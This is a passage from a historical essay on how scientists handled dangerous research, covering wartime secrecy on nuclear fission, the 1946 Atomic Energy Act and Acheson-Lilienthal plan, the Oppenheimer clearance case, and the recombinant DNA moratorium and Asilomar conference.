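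Park and colleagues also corrected both sides' wartime measurements, because everyone had used the same wrong value for how carbon scatters neutrons. Absorption here is in millibarns, a unit of the target area a nucleus presents to a neutron, and lower numbers are better.

| Material | Absorption, as measured in wartime | Absorption, corrected | Impurities, as equivalent parts per million of boron (corrected) |
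| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Siemens graphite (Germany) | 9.2 | 7.7 | 6.6 |
| AGX graphite (US) | 6.7 | 5.5 | 3.4 |
| Speer graphite (US) | 5.5 | 4.5 | 1.9 |
| AGOT graphite (US, for the first reactor) | 5.0 | 4.1 | 1.4 |
| Pure carbon | | 3.2 | 0 |

Bothe tried to subtract the effect of impurities and arrived at 7.5 for carbon itself. Another German physicist had calculated that a reactor could not work above 7.8. Fermi and Anderson's secret figure was 3.0, which would have strongly hinted that something was wrong with Bothe's sample. Bothe's result was probably a lucky mistake, since a repeat of the measurement in 1942 gave 4.9.

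But in April 1941 one of the Germans' own colleagues, Wilhelm Hanle, reported boron in the Siemens graphite. The German army acknowledged the impurities in a February 1942 review but still rejected carbon, because it considered purer material practically impossible to make. Coke, the raw material for graphite, was scarce, and the steel industry needed it. The Americans nearly gave up on graphite too, until they found an exceptionally pure petroleum coke in Pennsylvania.

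Secrecy about graphite therefore probably did not deny Germany a reactor. Some doubt remains, because publication in mid-1940 would have reached the Germans well before Bothe's test, when the army was less impatient for results. In 1947 a Siemens manager claimed that his firm could have supplied a small amount of purer graphite in 1940. Park and colleagues suspect he was thinking of heating the graphite to a higher temperature, which does not remove boron.

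Secrecy also had drawbacks. The British followed French scientists who had escaped to England in regarding carbon as an unlikely moderator, and Weart thinks the withheld American result could have changed the direction of their work. Silence could also suggest that secret work was under way. Szilard noted in April 1940 that Germany was reportedly preventing publications on uranium and working on it in secret. According to a third-hand account on the website of the bookseller JF Ptak Science Books, the lack of any American response to a Soviet discovery helped convince the Soviets that America was building a bomb.

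### Why the second attempt held

The war changed physicists' minds about secrecy. Ernest Lawrence, who ran the Berkeley laboratory, told Breit that he would have opposed the plan six months earlier, but now felt that the country was "essentially on a war basis". At the time, German troops were pursuing what was left of the French army.

In 1939 Szilard needed promises from laboratories in four countries, and one refusal was enough to defeat the plan. By mid-1940 the war had already led the British and French to keep quiet, so American physicists had much less reason to fear that somebody abroad would publish first. Breit needed only the cooperation of American journals, and one editor, John Tate of the *Physical Review*, handled nearly all the country's important physics papers.

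Breit promised that withheld papers would eventually appear with their original dates and an acknowledgement of the authors' public spirit. This must have made the sacrifice easier, but Weisskopf's cable had offered a similar way to protect priority, so the promise alone cannot explain why Breit's plan succeeded. Breit's promise was probably easier to believe because he was a member of the National Academy and had a committee behind him, while Szilard in early 1939 had no job. Szilard had worried particularly about younger physicists, and suggested a special fund to pay them if they held back work before they had made their names.

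The journals did later give physicists credit for the papers they had withheld. APS News' *How the Discovery Papers on Plutonium Were Finally Published* (2024) reproduces letters from March and April 1946 about 18 papers that had been voluntarily withheld. Two of these papers reported the discovery of plutonium. The *Physical Review* had received them in early 1941 and published them in April 1946. Two of the discoverers, Glenn Seaborg and Edwin McMillan, shared the Nobel Prize in Chemistry in 1951.

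*The conundrums of atomic secrecy*, a Physics Today review of a history of the subject, describes voluntary secrecy as giving way rapidly to the formal secrecy of the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the bomb. Fermi never came to like either kind. In a later talk, quoted in Esposito's *Fermi at Los Alamos and the early Britain's way to nuclear energy* (2008), he called secrecy "an unwelcome necessity of the war".

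### What Szilard wanted from the government

Szilard was trying to involve the government throughout this period. The Department of Energy's *Leo Szilard* records that he asked the US Army and Navy for research money in the summer of 1939 and got none. He then helped Albert Einstein write a letter warning President Roosevelt about atomic bombs. Roosevelt received it in October and responded by creating the uranium committee, and the Army and Navy provided $6,000 for materials. Badash and colleagues point out that Einstein asked in the letter for official backing and a link between the physicists and the administration, not for direct government funding. They doubt, however, that Szilard objected in principle to state money.

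Szilard also used the possible publication of his reactor paper to get the government's attention. When the government's uranium committee did little, Einstein wrote in March 1940 that the paper would be published unless somebody held it up, and asked whether anything should be done to stop it. Szilard feared a German bomb and would take help against it from colleagues, journals or the president, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that he wanted physicists to run their own affairs free of the state.

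Szilard objected to how the government used its control over the atomic bomb project. The Army forbade scientists to discuss work outside their own tasks, and he opposed the rule openly. He also thought scientists should lead the project. General Leslie Groves, its military head, had him watched and in 1942 drafted a letter proposing to intern him for the rest of the war.

In January 1944 Szilard urged Vannevar Bush, who had earlier directed the uranium research, to speed up the bomb, because he thought the public would not accept the sacrifices that peace required until it had seen what the weapon could do. By March 1945 he was arguing in a memorandum that America's vulnerability to atomic attack made international control essential.

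## The atomic scientists who asked for government control, 1945–1946

James Byrnes, soon to be Secretary of State, refused to pass Szilard's 1945 memorandum on to President Truman, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Leo Szilard's Fight to Stop the Bomb* (2016). After the bombing of Hiroshima that August, many of Szilard's colleagues campaigned publicly for a law under which the American government would own all the material that could fuel a bomb, and for an international body that would eventually take over from the government. Their campaign is the strongest counterexample to the idea that scientists who fear their own field want to govern it themselves. The case is complicated, though, because the campaign began as a fight against a government bill.

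### The May–Johnson bill

On 3 October 1945 Truman urged Congress to pass the May–Johnson bill, named after its two sponsors. General Kenneth Royall and an attorney, William Marbury, had worked on it for the War Department. They wanted maximum security and lasting military control, according to the National WWII Museum's *The Atomic Energy Act of 1946*. The bill would have put all forms of atomic energy, including research, under a commission of civilians and military officers. A researcher who broke its secrecy rules could have gone to prison for ten years. The maximum fine was $10,000 according to science writer Garisto's 2021 APS News article on the scientists' campaign, but $100,000 according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*.

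Some senior scientists defended the bill. Vannevar Bush and James Conant, another leader of wartime research, joined General Groves in telling the House of Representatives that only government control could prevent misuse and that the commission needed sweeping powers. Fermi and Lawrence found the bill acceptable. So did Robert Oppenheimer, who had led the bomb laboratory at Los Alamos, although TIME's *International* pages called his support half-hearted. He said total control should not be the pattern for the future, and that gossip among scientists was "the lifeblood of physics".

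In 1940, Fermi lost his temper when Szilard asked him to keep one measurement secret. Five years later, Fermi was willing to accept a bill full of secrecy rules, while Szilard lobbied for a rival bill. Neither man had a fixed position on secrecy. Szilard's main fear had changed from a German bomb to an arms race, which many of his colleagues thought secrecy would start.

*The Association of Manhattan District Scientists* summarises a manifesto in which some Manhattan Project scientists argued that if America kept its atomic research secret, other countries would do the same. No country would then know how far the others had got, and an aggressive government that believed it was ahead would be tempted to attack first.

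According to Garisto, the scientists had two other main objections. They wanted civilians in charge, and they thought secrecy would damage science. Opposition was strong at Chicago and Oak Ridge, where many researchers had put up with military control during the war and saw no reason for it in peacetime. Many of them regarded Groves as an anti-intellectual authoritarian.

TIME's *The Atomic Age* described scientists rushing "from their laboratories into the political fray" to oppose government control of atomic research. Some talked of breaking the Army's security rules to force a showdown. Yet one of the critics, the chemist Harold Urey, favoured a worldwide ban on making atomic weapons, as TIME also reported, and no self-governing body of scientists could have enforced that. A survey that month with a single question about the government's plan would have missed views like his and suggested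 that the scientists opposed regulation in general.

### How the scientists organised

The Army had made the campaign easier by gathering many scientists in a few laboratories. Scientists in Chicago sent telegrams to Los Alamos, and those at Oak Ridge telephoned New York. The argument was fiercest at Los Alamos, because many people there were loyal to Oppenheimer. In July 1945 he had talked Edward Teller out of circulating Szilard's petition against using the bomb on Japan without warning. Teller remembered Oppenheimer saying that scientists had "no business to meddle in political pressure of that kind".

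On 16 October 1945 Willy Higinbotham, a Los Alamos physicist, wrote to Chicago that his colleagues had not reached agreement. By the end of the month the four main sites had agreed to send people to Washington, where they would meet senators three times a week. The local groups formed a federation in November, with Higinbotham as its first chairman. It soon became the Federation of American Scientists, which had nearly 2,500 members by 1948, according to its *Our History*.

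Truman withdrew his support for the May–Johnson bill before the end of November. The scientists probably deserve much of the credit, since their protests had already led the House committee to start rewriting the bill. They were also lucky that senators were competing to take charge of the subject. Brien McMahon, a first-term senator from Connecticut, got himself made chairman of a new committee on atomic energy, held daily hearings and introduced his own bill on 20 December.

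### What the scientists wanted and what the 1946 Act gave them

McMahon's bill originally represented the views of the Manhattan Project scientists, according to the reference page *US Atomic Energy Act of 1946* from The President and the Bomb, a project on nuclear weapons and presidential power. The bill put civilians in charge and encouraged research and openness. Groves objected that its security provisions were too weak and that it gave the military too small a role. He also disliked the requirement that commissioners work full time, because he thought part-time posts would attract more eminent people.

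After months of amendments, Truman signed the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 on 1 August. It created an Atomic Energy Commission with five members, whom the president appointed with the Senate's consent.

| | What the scientists' movement wanted | What the Act did |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Material that can fuel a bomb | Public control under civilians | The commission owned all of it, and every plant able to make a bomb's worth in a reasonable time |
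| Weapons | Civilian control, then international control | The commission made them with the president's consent, and the president could hand them to the armed forces |
| Research | Freedom from military control | The commission had to support independent research and supply it with material, in amounts too small for a bomb |
| Information | Free exchange of scientific ideas | Data on weapons, bomb materials and nuclear power were secret unless the commission released them |
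| Other countries | An international agreement | Any later treaty would override the Act, but until safeguards existed, Americans could not share industrial information abroad |

The scientists accepted far more state power over materials than most regulation involves. Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, private citizens could not own any plutonium. But the Atomic Energy Commission could lend some to a university, and research on nuclear devices needed no licence.

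Controlling material rather than ideas made practical sense. Making enough uranium or plutonium for a bomb took enormous plants, so a rule about material could remove a large part of the risk with little effect on most physicists. Restricting ideas would interfere with their daily work and do less to reduce the risk, because foreign physicists could rediscover whatever the Americans concealed.

The line also suited the scientists, because controls on information restricted them, while controls on materials mainly restricted the Army and industry. In the autumn of 1945 the practical reason and the self-interested one led to the same demands, so we can't tell from the demands alone which mattered more.

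Self-interest seems a less sufficient explanation given what Congress did next. In February 1946 news broke of Soviet spying for atomic secrets. Groves may have leaked the story, according to the notes in Gregg Herken's *Brotherhood of the Bomb*. Some scientists tried to head off suspicion by cooperating with the FBI. Higinbotham met agents every week in a Washington coffee shop and briefed them on another campaign group, which the Bureau suspected of communist ties.

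Congress rewrote the secrecy rules. The final Act kept a sentence encouraging the free exchange of ideas, but its penalties were harsher than those in the bill the scientists had defeated. Someone who disclosed restricted data with intent to injure the United States could be executed if the jury recommended it. (Congress removed the death penalty in 1969, according to the notes in the U.S. Code.) Someone who disclosed it with only "reason to believe" that it would help a foreign nation could be imprisoned for up to ten years. The Act also required the FBI to investigate the "character, associations, and loyalty" of new staff and anyone else seeking access to restricted data.

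The military also regained some influence. A committee of officers could challenge the commission's decisions on military matters through the Secretaries of War and the Navy, and the president would settle the dispute.

The Federation of American Scientists still counts the Act among its achievements. Wendell Furry, a Harvard physicist who had gone to Washington for a local scientists' group, was less pleased. The Harvard Crimson's *Furry Fears Military Control in Atomic Bill* quoted him calling it "terrible but not as bad as it might have been". That seems fair. Scientists who cared only about their own freedom had little reason to celebrate the law, although they may have feared the alternative was worse.

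### An international owner for dangerous work

Most of the campaigners regarded an American law as a stopgap. In November 1945, 515 scientists from Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology called for "international cooperation of an unprecedented kind" (The Harvard Crimson, *Harvard, M.I.T. Scientists Stress Dangers of Secrecy*, 1945), but they did not offer a plan.

In March 1946, five consultants to the State Department produced a detailed plan. David Lilienthal, who ran a large public power agency, chaired the group, and Oppenheimer was its leading scientist. The other members were Chester Barnard, Charles Thomas and Harry Winne. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946) first rejected two simpler proposals. The group thought it unrealistic to rely on a treaty that merely outlawed the bomb. They thought adding international inspectors would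 not be enough either, because nations would still compete in the activities the inspectors were supposed to police.

Peaceful and military nuclear work look much the same until the late stages. A country that mines uranium and makes plutonium for power stations has already done much of the work of making a bomb. If this is legal, inspectors have to detect a small diversion of material or guess what the government intends to do later. Each country also has a reason to get as far ahead as the rules allow, in case the others cheat.

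The consultants proposed taking the dangerous work away from nations altogether. An international Atomic Development Authority would own or lease the world's useful deposits of uranium and thorium and run the dangerous plants itself. Any national uranium mine would then break the rules, so inspectors would only have to find it, without working out what it was for. Barnard and colleagues wanted the discovery of a violation to give other countries enough warning to respond.

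In the plan, the consultants distinguished between material and research, as the campaigners had at home. Acheson's committee of senior officials, which supervised the consultants, praised the plan in a covering letter for taking over only the dangerous activities and leaving national and private research as free as possible. The consultants also wanted an authority that would develop atomic energy and encourage basic science, because they thought one that only policed would fail.

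Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the American proposal to the United Nations in June 1946. In the consultants' version, a violation would mainly have served as a warning that gave other countries time to act. Baruch kept the international authority but wanted guaranteed penalties for violators, so he insisted that no member of the Security Council be able to veto them. The Soviet Union would therefore have had to give up its veto on a matter of national survival.

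The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order. Countries would first ban atomic weapons and destroy existing ones, which at the time were all American, and then discuss controls. On 30 December the UN's atomic energy commission voted ten to none to approve a report based largely on the American plan, according to a text republished by the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2023). But the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The plan could not work without the Soviet Union, and the talks never recovered.

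*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews several explanations for the plan's failure. Zaidi and Dafoe blame growing Cold War tension, worries about sovereignty, excessive secrecy and domestic politics. Boudreaux and colleagues emphasise the Soviet belief that the plan would lock in American dominance.

Baruch's demand about the veto gave the Soviet Union an easy reason to refuse, but the consultants' original plan would probably have failed too, although perhaps less quickly. It already favored the United States. One of the consultants' own tests for a good plan was that the United States should still be relatively secure if the plan collapsed, and they expected the American advantage to disappear only over a period of years. Meanwhile, the Soviet Union would have had to let foreigners survey its uranium while America had bombs and it had none. Stalin's government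 was also secretly building its own bomb.

### The scientists as government advisers

The 1946 Act gave scientists a formal place inside the government and created a regulator that was very friendly to those who had wanted civilian control. A General Advisory Committee of nine civilians advised the commission on technical matters, with Oppenheimer as chairman and Fermi, Conant and Rabi among its first members. Lilienthal became chairman of the commission itself.

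Some of the scientists were soon disappointed. In 1948 Louis Ridenour, a physicist who had campaigned for the McMahon bill, wrote Lilienthal an angry letter about the commission's leadership. Hewlett and Duncan, in *Atomic Shield*, the commission's official history, report that he blamed a reluctance to risk offending very conservative members of Congress or the armed forces. In August 1949 the Senate voted to require FBI investigations of everyone who held one of the commission's research fellowships, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *F. A. S. Newsletter* (1949). The 1946 Act had tied these checks to secret data and the commission's own staff, but under the new rule a young scientist could need one just to receive a grant.

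The committee's most serious disagreement with the government came in the autumn of 1949, after the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb. The commission asked whether America should begin a crash programme to build a hydrogen bomb, which could be hundreds of times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb. All eight members who attended the October meeting advised against it. They doubted that the existing design would work, worried that the effort would take resources from ordinary atomic weapons, and objected to a weapon with no natural limit on its power. Six thought America should never build one, while Fermi and Rabi wanted to link American restraint to a similar promise from other countries.

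Three of the five commissioners also opposed the crash programme. Truman nevertheless ordered work on the hydrogen bomb to go ahead in January 1950.

This was a defeat for the scientists, but it is weak evidence that regulators cannot be trusted. The experts gave their advice, most of the commission agreed with it, and an elected president used his authority to overrule them. Anyone who asks for public control of a technology has to accept that the public's representatives may want more of that technology. The commission was also an unusual regulator, since Congress had told it to make the weapons as well as control the material in them.

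The treatment of Oppenheimer is harder to excuse. In December 1953 the commission suspended his security clearance, which he needed to see and advise on secret information. Its chairman by then was Lewis Strauss, one of the two commissioners who had favoured the crash programme. The charges were mostly about Oppenheimer's past links with communists, many of which the government had known about for years, but they also included his opposition to the hydrogen bomb. A review board found him loyal but voted two to one against restoring his clearance, and in June 1954 the commission also voted against restoring it, by four to one.

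The commissioners in the majority said they were judging Oppenheimer's character and associations, not his advice. The 1946 Act required the FBI to investigate three things, and these were two of them. The scientists had fought the secrecy rules because they expected the rules to obstruct research, and the commission later used those rules to remove the country's best-known scientific adviser. Several other scientists who had opposed hydrogen weapons also faced hearings or investigations, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History.

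A scientist who watched this happen could reasonably have become warier of asking for a regulator, even if she still wanted the state to control plutonium. She could not choose who would run the agency seven years later, or stop its officials from using their power over secrets against people who gave unwelcome advice. Her worry would apply much less to an agency that inspected laboratories and had no secrets to protect. In 2022, decades after Oppenheimer's death in 1967, the US Department of Energy, which had inherited the commission's work, cancelled the decision against him because it judged the process unfair.

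## The pause on recombinant DNA and the Asilomar conference, 1973–1976

In the early 1970s molecular biologists found a possible danger in their own work. Unlike the Manhattan Project physicists, they were not building a weapon or working under military control. They agreed to put off certain experiments for about seven months, drafted safety rules at a conference at Asilomar, on the California coast, and handed the rules to NIH, which paid for much of their research. The resulting arrangement mixed self-governance with regulation, though people often cite the episode as the model of scientific self-governance. NIH could withhold grants from scientists who broke the rules, but companies were free to ignore them.

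### Tumour viruses in a gut bacterium

Bacteria carry some of their genes on small rings of DNA called plasmids, which they copy as they multiply. In 1972 researchers in California found that the enzyme EcoRI leaves "sticky" ends when it cuts DNA, so any two pieces cut with it can join. A biologist can therefore cut open a plasmid, join it to a fragment of DNA from a toad or a virus, and put the combined ring, called recombinant DNA, into a bacterium, which copies the foreign DNA along with its own.

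The obvious host was *Escherichia coli*, because biologists had studied it thoroughly. But *E. coli* also lives in the human gut and exchanges genes with other bacteria, some of which cause disease. Biologists worried that genes from a tumour virus might spread this way and cause cancer, or that an experiment might give bacteria a new toxin or resistance to a useful antibiotic. *The Asilomar Conference* (Grace, 2015) lists other fears, including gut bacteria that could digest cellulose, the main fibre in plants. These were all fears of an accident, and nobody had evidence that any of them would come true.

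In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, was preparing to put DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters, into *E. coli*. His student Janet Mertz described the plan at a workshop at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory in New York, and Robert Pollack, a microbiologist there, telephoned Berg to object. SV40 had already contaminated polio vaccine given to several million people, apparently without harm, but it made human cells in a dish look like tumour cells. Berg consulted other colleagues and that autumn postponed putting the DNA into bacteria. *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson, 1991) reconstructs these events from archives and interviews. Fredrickson was not a neutral historian, since he directed NIH from 1975 to 1981 and issued its guidelines.

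Fredrickson also describes an early failure of voluntary rules. Andrew Lewis, a young NIH virologist, had found hybrid viruses that carried SV40 genes and could reproduce on their own. James Watson, co-discoverer of DNA's structure and then director of Cold Spring Harbor, demanded samples and listed ways he could force Lewis to hand them over. Lewis wanted recipients to acknowledge the hazards in writing and take precautions. NIH eventually required such agreements, but some researchers who signed them did not keep them.

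Watson cared about safety at this stage. At a meeting on tumour viruses in January 1973, Francis Black of Yale argued that five or ten deaths might be worth accepting for progress against cancer. Watson answered that the dead could easily include people who had nothing to do with the research and would get none of the fame.

### The moratorium of 1974

In June 1973 Herbert Boyer, of the University of California, San Francisco, told a conference in New Hampshire that he and his collaborators had joined two plasmids carrying resistance to different antibiotics. The participants voted to send the National Academy of Sciences a letter asking it to study the hazards. They also voted to publish the letter. The Academy gave the job to Berg.

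Berg's small committee met in April 1974. By then, according to Time's *Doomsday*, scientists were requesting plasmids for the same type of tumour-virus experiment that he had given up. Berg, Baltimore and nine colleagues published their answer in *Science* that July, as *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (1974). They asked scientists throughout the world to defer two types of experiment:

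- making plasmids that could give bacteria a resistance to antibiotics, or an ability to form toxins, that they did not already have, including new combinations of resistance not found in nature;
- linking DNA from tumour viruses or other animal viruses to plasmids or other DNA that copies itself.

The biologists who raised the alarm also urged caution in joining animal DNA to bacterial plasmids and called for an international meeting early in 1975. They acknowledged that the risk was "potential rather than demonstrated". They asked the director of NIH to set up a committee to write guidelines, so they wanted a public agency involved from the beginning, although they did not ask for a law.

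In 1939, physicists tried to continue their experiments while keeping the results secret. The biologists instead paused experiments openly, and were much more successful. Many scientists protested, but everyone observed the moratorium, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*.

One reason is probably that the field was small. The virologist Michael Imperiale told Michigan Public (2025) that "a very tiny number of people" did this kind of work. The pause was also short and applied to everyone, so scientists who complied had less reason to fear losing a discovery to a rival, which had been one of Joliot's worries. Some governments also backed the pause through research funding. In France, officials reviewing research grants that summer imposed a similar pause.

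Support was partly self-interested. Stanley Cohen, Boyer's collaborator at Stanford, learned that the committee had met without any plasmid experts and feared that it would single out his area of research. He threatened to write a separate letter, and Berg then invited him to endorse the committee's. Cohen and Boyer both signed.

### The arguments at Asilomar

About 150 people met at Asilomar from 24 to 27 February 1975. Roughly 90 of them were American scientists invited for their expertise, and Berg chose the final list. Sixteen journalists also came, on condition that they file no stories until the meeting ended.

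On the second day, a panel on plasmids presented a long and cautious scheme for classifying experiments. Joshua Lederberg, a Nobel Prize-winning geneticist, was gravely concerned that the panel's recommendations might end up "crystallizing into legislation". Ephraim Anderson, a British bacteriologist who had dealt with epidemics, asked which panel members had experience handling organisms that cause them. They sheepishly admitted that they had too little. Watson, who had signed the 1974 letter, called for ending the moratorium without adopting the panel's categorical restrictions. Maxine Singer, an NIH biochemist and one of the organisers, asked him what had changed in six months.

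Watson and Lederberg are weak examples of the preference gap, because Watson had stopped supporting the pause and Lederberg had never signed the letter that asked for it. Lewis held out most steadily for caution at Asilomar. When the virus panel proposed to rely on existing safety guidelines for most experiments, he alone dissented, asking in a minority report that work with animal viruses wait for safer carriers of the DNA. A day later the whole panel endorsed the use of weakened carriers as well as secure laboratories.

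On the third evening the organisers brought in lawyers. Alexander Capron, a law professor, told the scientists that some regulation was necessary and that the public would insist on a say through government. Another law professor, Roger Dworkin, explained how injured people might sue them. He also alarmed them by suggesting that the Secretary of Labor might have the final word on their research, under the laws that protect employees. The alarm was intentional, and Time called it a "calculated shock treatment". One of the meeting's four non-scientists recalled, in Genetic Literacy Project's *The Asilomar conference and its lessons for the regulation of gene-editing* (2015), that their task was to make the scientists aware of how severe society's sanctions would be if a dangerous organism escaped.

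Fredrickson writes that the lawyers' predictions made the scientists determined to unite and finish the job themselves, and the organising committee spent the night drafting a statement. According to the encyclopedia entry *Asilomar Conference*, Berg put the reasoning most bluntly, warning that if the recommendations "look self-serving", scientists would risk "having standards imposed". The attribution is second-hand, but it fits Fredrickson's account of the evening.

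This is good evidence that the scientists governed themselves to pre-empt a law, with two qualifications. Wanting to avoid a law gave them a reason to make their own rules stricter, since lax ones would have convinced nobody. It also cannot explain why they raised the alarm. No legislature was threatening to control recombinant DNA in 1973, and scientists who wanted only to be left alone would have done better to keep quiet.

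On the last morning, Sydney Brenner, a molecular biologist from Cambridge, England, proposed a test vote on the words "Work should proceed, but with appropriate safeguards; the pause is over." An overwhelming majority agreed. Minutes before lunch, Berg called for a show of hands on the whole statement, and four or five people voted against it, including Lederberg, Watson and Cohen. Cohen protested that he could not support something without seeing the final wording. Anderson, who thought most of the participants were "innocents abroad", voted in favour because he had not had time to consider all the issues.

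### What the organisers left out

Grace reports that the organisers explicitly excluded two subjects, the genetic engineering of human beings and military uses. Scientists were already aware of the ethical questions. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* reports that Berg had corresponded with the bioethicist Leon Kass, and that the smaller 1973 meeting had explored the social implications of using viruses for genetic engineering.

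The narrow agenda probably made agreement possible in three and a half days, but it also limited what the rules could do. A sealed laboratory protects people from a scientist's carelessness but wouldn't stop a government from deliberately releasing an organism as a weapon.

The guest list was narrow. Philippe Kourilsky, a French participant, regretted the absence of ecologists "with a global point of view". Nobody from an African institution attended. Science for the People, a group of politically active scientists, asked in an open letter for the moratorium to continue until the public had a part in the decision. The letter's signers did not believe molecular biologists could regulate the work wisely on their own. Berg had invited one of them, the geneticist Jonathan Beckwith, who did not come. The organisers handed out the letter, but the participants never formally discussed it.

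Most participants did not know that Stanford and the University of California had applied for a patent on Cohen and Boyer's technique. South Seattle Emerald's *Scientists Came Together to Set Biosafety Standards at Asilomar* (2025) describes a man who knew and kept quiet. If the news had got out, people would have thought the scientists wanted any protocols that would let them lift the moratorium and profit, and that would probably have wrecked the meeting. The patent eventually earned about $255 million for the two universities and the inventors. This does not show that money shaped the rules, since most participants drafted them without knowing about the patent application. But they could not take into account a conflict of interest that nobody had told them about.

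### How the rules worked

*Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975), the organisers' final report, was based on the principle that the more dangerous an experiment seemed, the harder it should be for the organisms to escape. The organisers sorted experiments into minimal, low, moderate and high risk and described precautions for each level. They advised against a few experiments altogether, including any that used toxin genes or DNA from highly dangerous microbes.

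NIH's new advisory committee adopted the provisional statement as interim rules the day after the conference ended. It spent more than a year turning the statement into detailed guidelines, which Fredrickson released on 23 June 1976. The guidelines combined two kinds of barrier, as Singer (1977) explains in *A Summary of the National Institutes of Health (USA) Guidelines*. Physical containment, from P1 to P4, kept organisms inside the laboratory. Biological containment, from EK1 to EK3, meant using bacteria and plasmids that would do badly outside it.

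| Level | What it required |
| --- | --- |
| P1 | Standard good practice for handling microbes |
| P2 | Restricted access, no sucking liquids into pipettes by mouth, precautions against airborne droplets |
| P3 | Safety cabinets, and lower air pressure than in the rest of the building so that air flows inwards |
| P4 | An isolated facility designed for maximum containment |
| EK1 | The ordinary laboratory strain of *E. coli*, K12, which rarely settles in the human gut |
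| EK2 | A weakened strain or plasmid, with which the foreign DNA has at most a one in 100 million chance of surviving outside special laboratory conditions |
| EK3 | An EK2 system that has also passed tests in animals, including humans or other primates |

Scientists could weaken a strain by, for example, making it depend on unusual nutrients or die on contact with the bile salts in the gut. If a worker swallowed 1,000 bacteria from an EK2 system, the chance that any of them would keep the foreign DNA alive would be about one in 100,000. But ten litres of dense culture could hold some ten trillion bacteria, of which 100,000 would survive at the same rate. This helps explain why the guidelines always required physical containment as well, and generally forbade growing more than ten litres of any recombinant known to make a harmful product.

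Suppose a biologist wanted to copy the hen's gene for egg-white protein. She would probably start with a "shotgun" experiment, cutting up all of the hen's DNA and putting random fragments into bacteria. Nobody could know what else was on those fragments, so the guidelines required P3 and EK2. Once she had isolated the bacteria carrying her gene and shown that they contained nothing harmful, she could move them to P2 and EK1. If she could purify the gene to 99% before putting it into bacteria, and show it was harmless, she could skip the shotgun stage and start at either P2 with EK2 or P3 with EK1.

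To use monkey DNA, she would have needed either P4 and EK2 or P3 and EK3, because viruses hidden in primate DNA seemed more likely to infect people. At the start of 1977 NIH had not certified any EK3 system, so in practice she would have needed one of the very few P4 laboratories. The Asilomar statement would have allowed both the hen and the monkey experiments in a moderate-risk laboratory with weakened bacteria. NIH (1976) acknowledged that its rules were stricter than the conference's.

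The guidelines also prohibited some experiments, including any deliberate release of a recombinant organism into the environment. The estimates behind all these levels were educated guesses. In NIH's *Recombinant DNA Research Guidelines Draft Environmental Impact Statement* (1976), officials admitted that confidence in the rules rested "essentially upon the judgment of scientists".

### Who had to obey

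Eight of the 14 members of the NIH committee had been at Asilomar. One of them, Waclaw Szybalski, had voted against the statement there. Only one member, Emmette Redford, who was from a school of public affairs, came from outside science and medicine. But Fredrickson put the draft to a second committee that included advisers on law, ethics, consumer affairs and the environment, and held a public hearing in February 1976. The public had some say in the guidelines, but only after scientists had decided what the problem was and roughly how to solve it.

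NIH enforced the guidelines by making compliance a condition of funding. A scientist who applied for a grant had to estimate the hazard, state the containment she would use and certify that suitable facilities existed. Her institution had to set up a biohazard committee to check the facilities, and the scientists who reviewed her application for NIH also reviewed her safety plan. By January 1977 four other federal bodies, including the National Science Foundation and the Department of Defense, had applied the rules to their own grantees. Even so, the guidelines were not law, as the Congressional Research Service (1982) pointed out.

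Companies spending their own money faced no such pressure. Singer wrote that officials expected private laboratories to comply voluntarily and were looking for ways to extend the requirements to them. Scientists from Merck, General Electric and the drug company Searle had attended the conference, so the gap was a practical concern. It was one reason members of Congress soon proposed to replace the guidelines with a law.

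The arrangement suited academic biologists because they kept control of the technical judgments and because NIH, as a funder, could change its rules faster than Congress could amend a statute. NIH began to relax the rules substantially at the end of 1978. But the biologists also gave up some freedom. Researchers whose experiments now needed scarce high-containment laboratories had to wait or do something else, and biologists could not easily defy an agency that could stop their grants.

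### The dispute over Asilomar's legacy

Berg later judged the conference a success. In his account, scientists acted promptly and openly, even though this set back their own research, and so settled the matter before a permanent opposition could form. He doubted the method would work for later controversies, which he thought were harder to resolve because of economic interests and ethical conflicts. *Self-Regulation of Science* (Baskin, Gatter and colleagues, 2016) also uses the history of the first NIH guidelines to argue that scientists can regulate themselves effectively.

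Berg's account is too simple. The pending patent shows that economic interests were already present in 1975, and the matter was far from settled when the conference ended. Time reported that the scientists thought they had calmed public fear but had "only managed to fan it", and Fredrickson describes half a decade of recriminations, with fights in town meetings, courts and legislatures.

The historian and sociologist J. Benjamin Hurlbut (2025) makes a more basic criticism in *Taking responsibility*. He argues that Asilomar's lasting legacy is the approach to self-regulation that took shape there, rather than any particular rule. Scientists took responsibility for governing themselves, and with it the authority to define which risks counted. He thinks this approach may win public acquiescence and protect scientists' autonomy for a while, but has ultimately produced "reactive distrust".

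The first part of this argument seems right. The organisers had narrowed a broad set of worries about genetic engineering to a technical question about containment before anyone outside the field had a say. The claim about distrust is harder to assess. The public quarrels that followed are consistent with it, but scientists had just announced that their experiments might spread cancer, which could have frightened people however the meeting was run. Keeping quiet and having the risk revealed later might have been worse.

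Sheldon Krimsky, who published a history of the controversy in 1982, criticised the choice of participants, the limits on discussion and the lack of public involvement. According to Fredrickson's summary, Krimsky suggested that the organisers could have sought nominations from specialists in infectious disease and invited groups concerned with the environment and workplace safety. He admitted that they would then have risked losing control of the issues. The organisers saw that as a serious drawback, but it was more or less what Science for the People wanted.

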